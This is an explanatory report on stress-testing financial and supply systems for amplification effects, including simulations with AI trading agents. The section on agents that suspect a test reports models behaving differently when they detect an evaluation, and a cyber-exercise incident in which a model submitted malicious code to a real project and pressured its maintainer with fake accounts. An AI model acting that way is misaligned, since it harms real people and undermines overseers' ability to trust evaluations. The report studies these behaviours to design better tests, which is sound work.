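Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, modelled losses that spread between banks even when none of them owes another anything. The model has three assumptions. A bank keeps a fixed ratio of debt to equity, which is what remains of its assets after subtracting its debts, so after a loss it sells assets and repays debt. It sells some of everything it owns, in proportion to its holdings. Each sale then lowers the asset's price in proportion to the amount sold. In plain notation,

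sales = assets × (debt ÷ equity) × percentage fall in the value of the assets

further price fall = total sales × price impact

With many banks and assets, the designer works out each bank's sales, splits them by asset, adds up the sales of each asset, and applies that asset's price impact. The calculation needs every bank's debts and holdings, and an estimate of how far sales move prices. It leaves out some ways a bank can avoid selling, such as recognising a loss later.

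In this model, splitting a large bank into many small ones with the same debts and holdings does not change the result, because together they sell just as much. By the same logic, sixty small funds whose agents follow the same selling rule lower prices as much as one fund of their combined size. A regulator who watched only the largest firms would miss these funds.

Greenwood and colleagues also distinguished the banks that others' sales would hurt most from the banks whose own sales would do the most harm. They applied the model to 90 European banks in 2011, assuming that the government debt of five troubled countries lost half its value. HSBC was the largest bank but did not rank among the ten most harmful. Bankia, a much smaller Spanish bank, was in the top ten because it would have had to sell nearly all its assets, many of which other banks also held.

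There is modest evidence that the channel exists. Among 49 listed banks, the share prices of those more exposed to other banks' sales fell more between the start of 2010 and July 2011, even after the study allowed for the banks' direct exposure to the troubled debt.

### An example worked through

Suppose funds hold £100 billion of one asset, financed by £25 billion of equity and £75 billion of debt, so their assets are four times their equity. Their agents sell to restore that ratio whenever the price falls. Each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.1%. That is ten times the impact Greenwood and colleagues assumed for large European markets, so the example suits a fairly small market.

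A shock now lowers the price by 2%. The funds lose £2 billion, which leaves them with assets of £98 billion and equity of £23 billion. Four times £23 billion is £92 billion, so the agents sell £6 billion of the asset. That lowers the price by another 0.6%, which causes another loss and another round of sales.

The amplification ratio is the size of each round of knock-on damage divided by the size of the round before it. Here it is

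(assets ÷ equity − 1) × assets × price impact = (4 − 1) × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3

Each price fall is therefore 0.3 times the one before. If a is the ratio, the falls add up to

total fall = shock × (1 + a + a² + a³ + …) = shock ÷ (1 − a)

which is 2% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9%. The reactions have made the shock less than half as bad again.

That assumes the usual buyers are there. If all the agents sell at once and buyers withdraw, the price impact might triple to 0.3% for each £1 billion. The ratio is then 0.9, and the total approaches 2% ÷ 0.1, or 20%.

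| Rounds of sales | Total fall if buyers stay | Total fall if buyers withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| No limit | 2.9% | 20.0% |

First-round sales differ by only 1.2 percentage points between the two columns. Many simple models include only this round, and a designer using one would conclude that the buyers hardly matter. At a ratio of 1, each round of sales is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit.

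This linear approximation fails for large falls because it treats the funds as if they still held £100 billion after every sale. Once the price has fallen by more than 25%, the formula implies that the funds sell more than they own. If the designer recalculates the holdings after each round, the first total barely changes, at 2.8%, but the second drops from 20% to about 9%, because the funds have less left to sell each time. The formula can also underestimate the fall. A 20% fall might frighten off the remaining buyers, which would raise the price impact again, or make lenders demand their money back. A ratio near 1 is best read as a warning that the system could break, since the exact size of the fall depends on things the formula omits.

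### When agents act before people can step in

Speed matters in two ways. Selling £6 billion in a minute moves the price further than selling it over a week, because some buyers need time to find the money or get approval. Fast selling therefore raises the ratio itself. It also lets more rounds happen before anyone intervenes. After n rounds,

fall so far = shock × (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose an official needs twenty minutes to halt trading. If people ran the funds and took an hour for each round, the price would be only 2% down when trading stopped. If agents completed a round every minute and buyers had withdrawn, it would be almost 18% down. If the buyers remained, the agents' speed would make little difference, because the fall would end at 2.9%. An authority worried about fast agents should therefore find out how close the ratio is to 1 before trying to slow them down.

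The example can be used to test two kinds of safeguard: circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone once the price has fallen by a set amount, and kill switches, which stop particular agents. The table starts from the case where buyers have withdrawn and uses the linear formula throughout.

| Safeguard | Final fall |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Pause once the fall passes 5%; buyers return | 6.1% |
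| Pause once the fall passes 5%; buyers stay away | 20% |
| Switch off half the selling agents after one round | 5.3% |
| Switch off half the selling agents after ten rounds | 14.3% |
| Switch off half the selling agents after one round, which also doubles the price impact | 20% |

The totals are all lower if the designer lets the holdings shrink, but their order stays the same.

A pause in trading limits the fall only if buyers come back. In the second row, the price has fallen by 5.4% when trading stops, and the funds still have £4.9 billion to sell. If the price impact returns to normal during the pause, those sales and the later rounds lower the price by only another 0.7 percentage points. If nobody returns, the pause just delays the rest of the fall. Buyers came back after the five-second pause of May 2010. But a pause could also make the fall worse if agents learn which price triggers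 it and rush to sell before the price gets there.

The kill switch halves the ratio, because only half of the holdings are still under pressure. If each round takes a minute, waiting ten minutes for a manager's approval removes most of the benefit. The switch also leaves the funds it stops with assets about 4.4 times their equity, and their lenders may object.

The last row is the most relevant to shared models. If the sellers' and buyers' agents run on the same model, shutting it down removes both. Half the selling at twice the price impact gives the same ratio of 0.9, so the shutdown achieves nothing. Before relying on a provider's kill switch, the designer should use the dependency map to check who else the switch would stop.

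### Work that moves to a rival

In an outage, second-round effects spread as the agents' work moves elsewhere, rather than through price changes. Physicists study similar cascades in power grids, where a failed line's load shifts to other lines. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) describes how a cascade in August 2003 cut off power to 55 million people in northeastern North America.

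The best-known model comes from Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Each point in the network can carry somewhat more than its usual load. In the notation of *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013),

capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. When one point fails, its load moves to others. Any point whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the calculation continues until nothing else fails. Motter and Lai found that real networks withstood random failures well, but that losing a single heavily loaded point could disable almost the whole network. The 2018 study found a threshold in the size of the first failure. Below it, most of the network survives, and above it the network falls apart.

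The same threshold appears in a small example with AI providers. Four providers handle 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tasks an hour, and each has 25% spare capacity. If one fails and its customers spread out in proportion to the others' size, the rest survive only if

α ≥ s ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the failed provider's share of the work. With α at 25%, they can absorb the loss of a provider with up to 20% of the work. The loss of either of the two largest brings down all the others.

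Customers might not spread out so evenly. Suppose the smallest provider, which handles a tenth of the work, fails and all its customers have chosen the 20,000-task provider as their back-up. That provider then has 30,000 tasks but capacity for only 25,000, so it fails too. If all 30,000 tasks then move to the next provider, it also fails, followed by the largest, and all the work stops. The designer therefore needs to know where each customer would go, as well as how much spare capacity each provider has.

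Refusing work beyond capacity can act as a circuit breaker for overload. If the largest provider fails, the other three can keep handling 75,000 tasks an hour by making the remaining 25,000 wait, but they will all fail if they accept everything. Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found a similar effect in a model of networks with unevenly spread loads, where deliberately removing some parts straight after the first failure made the cascade much smaller. Refusing customers is unpopular, and a provider's contracts may limit it, so the organisers should ask each provider in advance whom it would refuse first.

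The model leaves out what happens to refused work. Agents that retry every few seconds add to the load, and the staff who take over the 25,000 tasks have limited capacity. The model also treats a provider as either working or failed, although real services often slow down before they fail.

### Lost confidence and copied mistakes

For a first estimate of lost confidence, the designer can count how many further failures each failure causes on average. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) used this number to work out the chance that a cascade never starts. If m is the average and stays below 1,

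total affected = first affected ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose that 1,000 customers whose wages are missing move their money to another bank, and that each customer who leaves prompts an average of 0.5 others to follow. In total, 2,000 customers leave. If the average is 0.9, 10,000 leave. The designer could estimate this average, m, from past withdrawals. But if news reaches every customer's agent at once, it does not need to spread from one agent to the next, so the designer should treat the withdrawals as a single jump and estimate how many agents would act on the news.

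When agents copy each other's outputs, m is the number of agents that read a typical output multiplied by the share of them that would repeat a mistake in it. If eight agents read each wrong entry in a shared log and one in ten repeats it, m is 0.8, and each original mistake leads to five in total, counting itself. If sixteen agents read it, m is 1.6 and the mistake keeps spreading until few agents are left to copy it. Limiting how many agents can read the log may be as effective as improving the model. The share has to come from tests of the actual agents, since in Vaid's experiments some models copied a cheat almost every time and one never did.

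Losses through one channel can also cause losses through another, so calculating each channel separately understates the total. Suppose that each £1 of loss causes 30p of further loss through forced sales and 40p through withdrawals. Calculated separately over all rounds, the two channels add 43p and 67p to an initial loss of £1, for a total of £2.10. When they are calculated together, each £1 of loss from either channel causes another 70p in the next round, and the total is about £3.30.

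### What central banks have found

The European Central Bank (ECB) has built several models that link these channels with real data. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them to follow a shock through 96 banks, 21,000 investment funds and the euro area's insurers. In each round, the model passes on losses from defaults and lets firms with spare cash lend to those without. Firms that are still short of cash take money out of funds or sell assets, which lowers prices. The model then checks for new defaults, and the rounds continue until the losses are close to zero.

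The shock lowered the banks' main capital ratio by 2.39 percentage points. Later rounds lowered it by another 0.29 points, adding 12% to the initial loss. If every round shrank by the same proportion, the amplification ratio would be about 0.11. Most of the extra loss came from funds selling shares to repay their investors, and the funds were affected more than the banks.

A related analysis in the same article simulated defaults among the organisations that owed money to 15 large banks. When defaults tended to happen together, as in past data, the average loss hardly changed, but the loss in a one-in-twenty bad case nearly doubled. The earlier calculation with ten firms and a shared model showed the same pattern.

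The effect on the wider economy can be much larger than the effect on banks. Budnik, Balatti and colleagues (2019), in *Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system*, let 91 banks cut their lending after losses and fed the resulting shortage of credit back into the economy. Output fell by 2.4% over three years in the original scenario. The shortage of credit lowered it by another 1.6 percentage points, and by more in countries whose banks began with little capital. Debts between banks also reduced their capital ratio by a further 0.75 percentage points in the paper's summary, or 1.75 in its main text.

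Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy*, ran the 2025 scenario under different assumptions about how banks respond. When banks kept lending as before, their capital ratio fell by 3.5 points. Letting them shrink their balance sheets reduced that fall by 0.83 points. Once the model included the damage to borrowers, the banks lost 0.27 points of that gain, and economic output fell by about 2 more points. The banks still ended up with higher capital ratios than if they had kept lending, but everyone else was worse off. A test of AI agents could mislead in the same way if it measured only how fast each firm recovered, because a firm can recover quickly by refusing customers or sending its backlog to someone else.

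These models provide little direct evidence about agents. *Beyond the single bank* (Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw, 2025) concluded that the ECB's extensions increased the banks' losses only marginally, but noted that they did not test risks such as cyber attacks. The models also start with falls in prices and output, whereas the harm from an outage spreads through missed payments and overloaded back-ups. The 12% is therefore not a suitable estimate for an outage.

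### How much depends on assumed behaviour

The results of these calculations depend heavily on what the modeller assumes people will do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Budnik and colleagues, who compared three estimates of what 18 large banks would earn over three years in the same bad scenario. If the banks did not change their business, they lost about €65 billion. If they reacted as banks had in the past, they lost more than €120 billion. When the banks themselves said what they would do, they expected a profit of about €25 billion, largely because they were more optimistic about their earnings once the official test's restrictions no longer applied.

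A single rule about which assets banks sell can matter as much. In the model of Greenwood and colleagues, when banks sold some of every asset they held, the knock-on losses came to 245% of their equity, six times the direct loss. When they could sell only government bonds, the figure was 23%, because their sales no longer lowered the value of loans. The ECB's 12% also depends on the assumptions by Grassi and colleagues that funds make little use of their cash reserves and never stop investors from withdrawing. Relaxing either assumption could reduce the second-round losses.

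The objection is a good reason to distrust any single total, but the calculation is still useful. Leaving out reactions assumes that nobody reacts, which is usually a worse assumption. The designer can replace some of the guesses about agents by running the agents. Firms can say what their staff would do, although the 18 banks show how optimistic such answers may be.

Errors in the guesses also matter more when the amplification ratio is close to 1. A change in the ratio from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the total from 1.4 to 1.7 times the first shock, while a change from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from five to ten times. The designer should run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high value for each reaction, and spend the most effort on measuring whichever reaction brings the ratio close to 1, which in the example of the funds is whether the buyers stay.

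## Simulating the system with AI agents in it

Round-by-round calculations assume that all members of a group react alike, and many of the assumed reactions are guesses. An agent-based simulation represents each firm, customer or hospital with its own simulated actor, so their reactions can differ. The "agent" in the method's name, which predates AI agents, means any simulated actor, however simple. If the actors that represent AI agents run on real AI models, their behavior can also replace some of the guesses.

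A simulation of the system needs actors that follow rules, a market or network that connects them, and repeated rounds in which they respond to what just happened. Suppose 100 hospitals each use 10 packs of a medicine a day and order enough every evening to bring their stock back to 50 packs. Their only wholesaler can deliver 1,000 packs a day. One evening it delivers only 700, which leaves each hospital with 47 packs.

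Twenty of the hospitals have a rule that doubles their target to 100 packs after a short delivery. The next evening they order 63 packs each, and the other 80 hospitals order 13 each. The wholesaler can again deliver 1,000 packs, but it has orders for 2,300, so it divides them in proportion to the orders. The 20 hospitals get about 27 packs each and the others get fewer than six, although every hospital used ten that day. Over the following days, stocks at the 80 hospitals fall towards 37 packs, while stocks at the 20 rise towards 87. The average stays at 47, so a calculation for the average hospital would not show a problem.

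In a simulated market, the actors are traders, who affect one another through prices. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates traders that follow the trend, trade at random, or buy after deep falls, along with market makers, which normally offer both to buy and to sell. Each market maker withdraws when price volatility exceeds its own limit. The study ran the simulation 500 times because chance makes every run different.

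*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) simulated 500 institutions, 1,000 random traders and a market maker over 5,040 rounds, equal to about 20 years of trading. It assumed that AI institutions receive similar signals and human ones receive independent signals. Because the similarity is assumed, the model can show how similar AI traders would affect a market but can't test whether real AI traders are similar.

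### When a language model decides

When a language model replaces the rules, the software describes the situation to it in words each round, the model returns an order, and the simulated market carries it out. A hospital's actor could then use the wholesaler's explanation for the short delivery to judge whether the shortage will last, which the doubling rule cannot do. The model may also return different orders from one run to the next in identical circumstances.

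Calling the model for every decision gets expensive. If 400 actors each decide every four minutes for an hour, one run needs 6,000 replies from the model, and 50 runs need 300,000. Some researchers settle for a handful of runs. Others ask the model in advance what it would do in about a hundred situations, record how often it buys or sells in each, and have the simulated actors follow those rates. The Bitcoin study used a language model only to suggest the traders' traits, and the traders then followed fixed rules.

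*Agentic Trading* (2026) treats simulation as a way to generate hypotheses about stress, and noted in May a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents together affect a market. Several such studies have appeared since, but treating simulation results as hypotheses still seems right, because each simulated market contains choices that nobody has checked against a real market with many AI agents in it.

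### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that matches the herding simulations Breeden had mentioned to MPs. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments.

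The project will compare these managers with others that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. It will study how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Without this comparison, nobody could tell whether the models or the market's design had caused a crash in a market full of language models.

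BIS also aims to examine how agents amplify stress and to explore interventions that change their behaviour. It promises a proof of concept and a report on the simulation's design, the experiments, observations of the models and questions for further research. The launch material contained no findings and described the project as ongoing.

BIS intends the simulation to be reusable, so the Bank could later use it to run the opening shock of an exploratory scenario. But portfolio managers are a fairly narrow choice of actor, and the simulation would need considerable rebuilding to cover payment agents, which have deadlines, or coding agents, which do not trade.

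### What happened in the simulated markets

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to a stress scenario. Three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, managed 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times each. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation. Luna sold in 77% of those cases and the other two in all of them, and they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

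Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 simulated agents that followed these rates into a market for one stock worth $100 a share. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. Each agent made a decision once every four minutes, and they ran each setting 50 times. The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. An order to sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6%, and a crash the size of the one in May 2010 lowered it by 9.2%.

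With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it did so in every run, whichever model they followed. An authority that ran the test when adoption was low could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer held after a modest increase in adoption. Two hundred agents hold only half as many shares as the ten-minute order sold, but they sell them all within about four minutes, before the other traders can absorb them.

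The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents and different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Ten-minute sell order | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents ignore news without a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
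| All agents' orders freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three safeguards | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking the news does not help when agents are reacting to prices. The freeze helps against all three shocks because it works on prices, without waiting for the model to finish reasoning. But the pause that American exchanges apply to large shares never started in 300 runs with the headline and 200 or 400 agents. It starts when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling along with the price.

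A small change to the loss limit made agents sell at a 3% loss instead of stopping. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. The large crash also deepened to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents made decisions more often, once every minute.

These results are for a small market in which a $12 million sale moves the price by 2.6%. All the AI agents in a run follow the same model, and the other traders never panic. The ranking of the safeguards is probably more reliable than the size of any price fall.

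Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had language models make new decisions in every round. In their market, an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. So correlated behaviour can help, as long as what the agents have in common is correct.

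The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of language models, the average pricing error grew to five to seven times its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed. This was a very harsh test because the comments were unanimous and told the agents how to trade. The researchers also ran each setting only three times.

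Ross and colleagues also showed why adding agents does not average away a shared mistake. The part of each agent's order that mispricing does not explain has a variance σ² (a measure of how much it varies), and ρ is its average correlation between agents. For N agents,

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In a separate trial with seven models, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding agents could not bring the variance of the average below 0.010. By this formula, 20 agents come within 6% of that floor. A designer would therefore learn more from adding models and instructions than from adding thousands of identical agents, although the total size of the agents' orders still has to match the market.

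Even identical models do not always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Programs that learn by trial and error all withdrew, even from a sound fund, because past losses had taught them not to stay invested. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they split unpredictably when the fund's health was middling. In that range, economic theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone leaving, and identical models formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate clue about the fund, they acted more alike. Giving agents different data may therefore sometimes reduce variety in their behaviour, whereas in the counter-argument that Hall described it preserves variety.

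Payment systems have had less attention. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. The model had $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment to come. It held back the small payments in all ten runs, and still did so in seven out of ten when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.1%.

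Aldasoro and Desai call this prudent, and for one bank it may be, but every payment one bank holds back is money another bank does not receive. If all the banks' agents wait for incoming money before paying out, each may be left waiting for the others. The experiment had only one agent, so a system-wide simulation would have to start with the interaction of several, which Aldasoro and Desai left to later work.

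### Running a simulation for a stress scenario

The same steps would serve for trading agents or for agents that order a hospital's medicines.

1. Choose the models and versions that organisations actually use, in the proportions that the dependency map records. If 60% of hospitals use one model, 60% of the simulated hospitals should too.
2. Copy the real instructions, tools and limits. Organisations that want to keep their instructions private can run their own agents on the scenario and return only the decisions.
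3. Replay a known episode, such as last winter's medicine shortage, before trying an invented one. If the simulation is set up on one episode, check it against another.
4. Change one feature at a time. Wang and Saxena used the same 50 sequences of random events in every setting, so that a difference between settings did not come from luck.
5. Repeat every run, and decide how many repeats are enough before seeing the results.
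6. Report the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

The limits on simulated agents should come from running software, because descriptions of it can be wrong. Wang and Saxena checked the published code of seven trading systems and found that none enforced a position limit or an automatic sale outside the language model. One system's code lacked the risk-control agent that its paper described.

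Ten repeats are fewer than they seem. If something never happens in n runs, its true frequency could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is 26% for ten runs, 6% for 50 and 1% for 300. So o3's ten identical answers leave room for it to behave differently about a quarter of the time.

The spread also has more than one source, and repeating the market runs measures only the market's randomness. With 800 Gemini agents, the ten-minute sell order became a crash in 92% of runs. The agents' behaviour in each situation was based on only nine answers from the model, and when Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew those answers at random, the crash rate ranged from 0% to 100%. For the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents, the same check gave a range of 15.8% to 18.1%, which is narrow enough to use. Reporting only "92%" and "17.3%" would make the two results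 look equally reliable.

### Reasons to doubt the results

Small changes in wording can affect agents' behaviour a lot or hardly at all. When Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with four alternatives, such as "important" and "time-sensitive", o3 gave the same answer every time. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases whether the headline reported an investigation, a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. But in earlier experiments with pricing agents, small changes to the instructions moved prices a lot. Designers should therefore test several wordings for each task, including those that organisations use.

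Models are also trained on accounts of past crises, which complicates replaying a known one. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 about explosions at the White House. With the original wording, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. The designer can run both a faithful replay and a disguised one, with different names, dates and figures, and compare the results to estimate how much the model has memorised. A model might still recognise a famous crash from its price pattern.

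By the time Aldasoro and Desai published, o3 was no longer available in ChatGPT's web interface. They repeated their main scenarios on GPT-5 and got consistent answers, but designers cannot count on results carrying over to a new model. When shown a fake tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions and Luna in none, so switching models could reverse a firm's result overnight. Authorities would do better to keep the simulation ready and rerun it when a widely used model changes than to keep relying on one report.

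Most of these simulations also leave out people who might step in. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the agents' orders arrive within about four minutes, so a manager who needs ten minutes to switch them off would change little. But in a medicine shortage that builds over days, a pharmacist has time to phone a neighbouring hospital. Designers can add simulated staff with response times measured in real drills.

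Those simulated staff need limited capacity. Aldasoro and Desai found that an agent tended to refer suspicious instructions to a person, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. That is sensible for one agent on a normal day, but if a thousand agents refer instructions in the same ten minutes, the staff will have a queue and payments will stop, even though every agent behaved well.

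### Agents that suspect a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, threatens any simulation because the model may then behave differently. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, including whether it keeps to the limits they set.

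There is evidence that models sometimes act differently when they notice they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company said little about the effect's size or direction.

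peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure it on one task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

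An invented example shows how badly this could mislead a stress test. Suppose that an agent breaks its limits in 30% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the organisers will see

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

and may conclude that the agent is five times safer than it is. Discarding the suspicious runs would help only at great expense, since the organisers would need 1,250 runs to collect 50 of the others. Those 50 might also be unusual in some way that made the agent less suspicious.

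AISI's study of its own incident suggests that convincing the agent that the situation is real may not be enough. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

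Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

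Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. Organisers of a stress test should therefore watch what agents do and give little weight to their questionnaire answers. In the Bank N scenario, the same behaviour could undermine a supplier's plan to stop the incident by telling every agent that the alarming notice was harmless. Agents already partway through their transfers might acknowledge the message and carry on, so the supplier needs a switch outside the model that blocks the transfers.

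A model may act more recklessly than it would in real life if it believes its surroundings are simulated, or more carefully if it believes someone is judging its conduct. In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But in 89% of its runs, Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so its figure may be too high. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only more suspicious.

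They still recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its real target simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly, because just 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replay, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

The problem is probably smaller for parallel reactions than for cheating or collusion. Selling shares after bad news breaks no rule, so a model that suspects a test has little reason to hide that it would sell. But the suspicion could make it more sceptical of the news. Luna nearly always held its shares after the Associated Press tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually replying that the item needed confirmation. We can't tell from these replies whether it would be as careful with a customer's money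 outside a test.

To estimate how detecting a test changes an agent's behaviour, organisers can run each scenario with and without a line that mentions a test, as peralice did, and publish both results. A firm can also feed live data to a copy of its working agent and block the copy's orders before they reach the market. On ordinary days, the copy should make similar decisions to the real agent. If the simulated agent behaves differently from them on a replay of one of those days, either it has detected the test or the simulation has left out information that the real agent receives.

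## Running the test with firms and acting on the findings

A simulation can show what an agent does after reading a false headline, but the organisers have to ask a bank what it expects from its back-up provider, and ask the provider whether it would agree. The Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario is the best example of how to do this. It didn't involve AI, but most of its steps would carry over to a test of agents.

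### How the Bank ran its first exercise

The Bank launched the exercise in June 2023 to study British government bonds (gilts), sterling corporate bonds, related derivatives, and repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it to both. Participants accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023, according to the Bank of England's final report (2024). About 50 firms can therefore cover much of a market with thousands of members, although this sample leaned towards large firms.

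Before settling on the scenario, the Bank's staff asked participants how much they would gain or lose if various prices moved, and in what order they would draw on their sources of cash. The staff put the answers into their own model, which estimated how a given scenario would affect each firm.

The scenario covered ten working days. Participants received a day-by-day story and paths for about 40 market variables, with gilt yields rising by 1.15 percentage points. In the story, a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted and several countries' credit ratings fell by one notch. It stopped with a downturn looming and nothing resolved. This was sensible, because a firm that knew the crisis would end on day ten would have little reason to hoard cash.

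Round one began in November 2023. Pension schemes, funds and insurers worked out how the shock would affect them each day and wrote down what they would do and why. Banks described what they would buy and which clients they would lend to. Everyone also estimated how much margin they would pay to or receive from other participants. Margin is the cash or bonds that one side of a trade hands over to protect the other from a loss. The staff queried answers that looked odd, added up the responses, and scaled the totals to account for firms outside the exercise.

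The staff used these answers to design the second round. They met participants, told them where they seemed to have misjudged each other, and made the scenario worse where the first answers had shown strain. In the harsher scenario, the extra yield on corporate bonds rose further, and repo and hedging became harder to get. Firms then reported what they would change. The staff also talked to about 20 firms outside the exercise, including trading firms, rating agencies and advisers to pension funds, which gave the staff some check on the participants' accounts.

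Two rounds may be too few for a system close to breaking. In the earlier example of the funds whose buyers withdrew, the price eventually fell by 20%, but it had fallen by only 5.4% after two rounds of sales. The Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would cause large further sales, so stopping at two rounds probably did little harm. An exercise on fast agents might need more. It could add them with little extra effort by running copies of the agents through the extra rounds while the managers answer only twice.

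### What the firms had misjudged

The shock produced about £94 billion of margin calls on firms other than banks. Nearly all of these calls were on pension schemes, insurers and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. These firms could mostly meet the calls with bonds they already held. Problems began when they tried to refill their reserves. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and some schemes raised the money by selling corporate bonds, directly or through other funds.

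Together, pension schemes, funds and insurers wanted to sell about £6.5 billion of highly rated sterling corporate bonds. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. In round two, most banks expected to cut the amount they would hold by at least a fifth. Other buyers would have come in, but only slowly. The Bank of England calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which a market that was working normally suddenly has far more sellers than buyers, and prices have to fall fast before anyone will trade.

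The gilt market held up better. Investors sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, which used 70% of banks' capacity to absorb them at prevailing terms. But this result was fragile, because another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used the rest. It was also out of date by the time the Bank published its report in November 2024. The exercise used firms' positions from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market, but they had since become net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks then cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, and the market might not have been able to absorb them.

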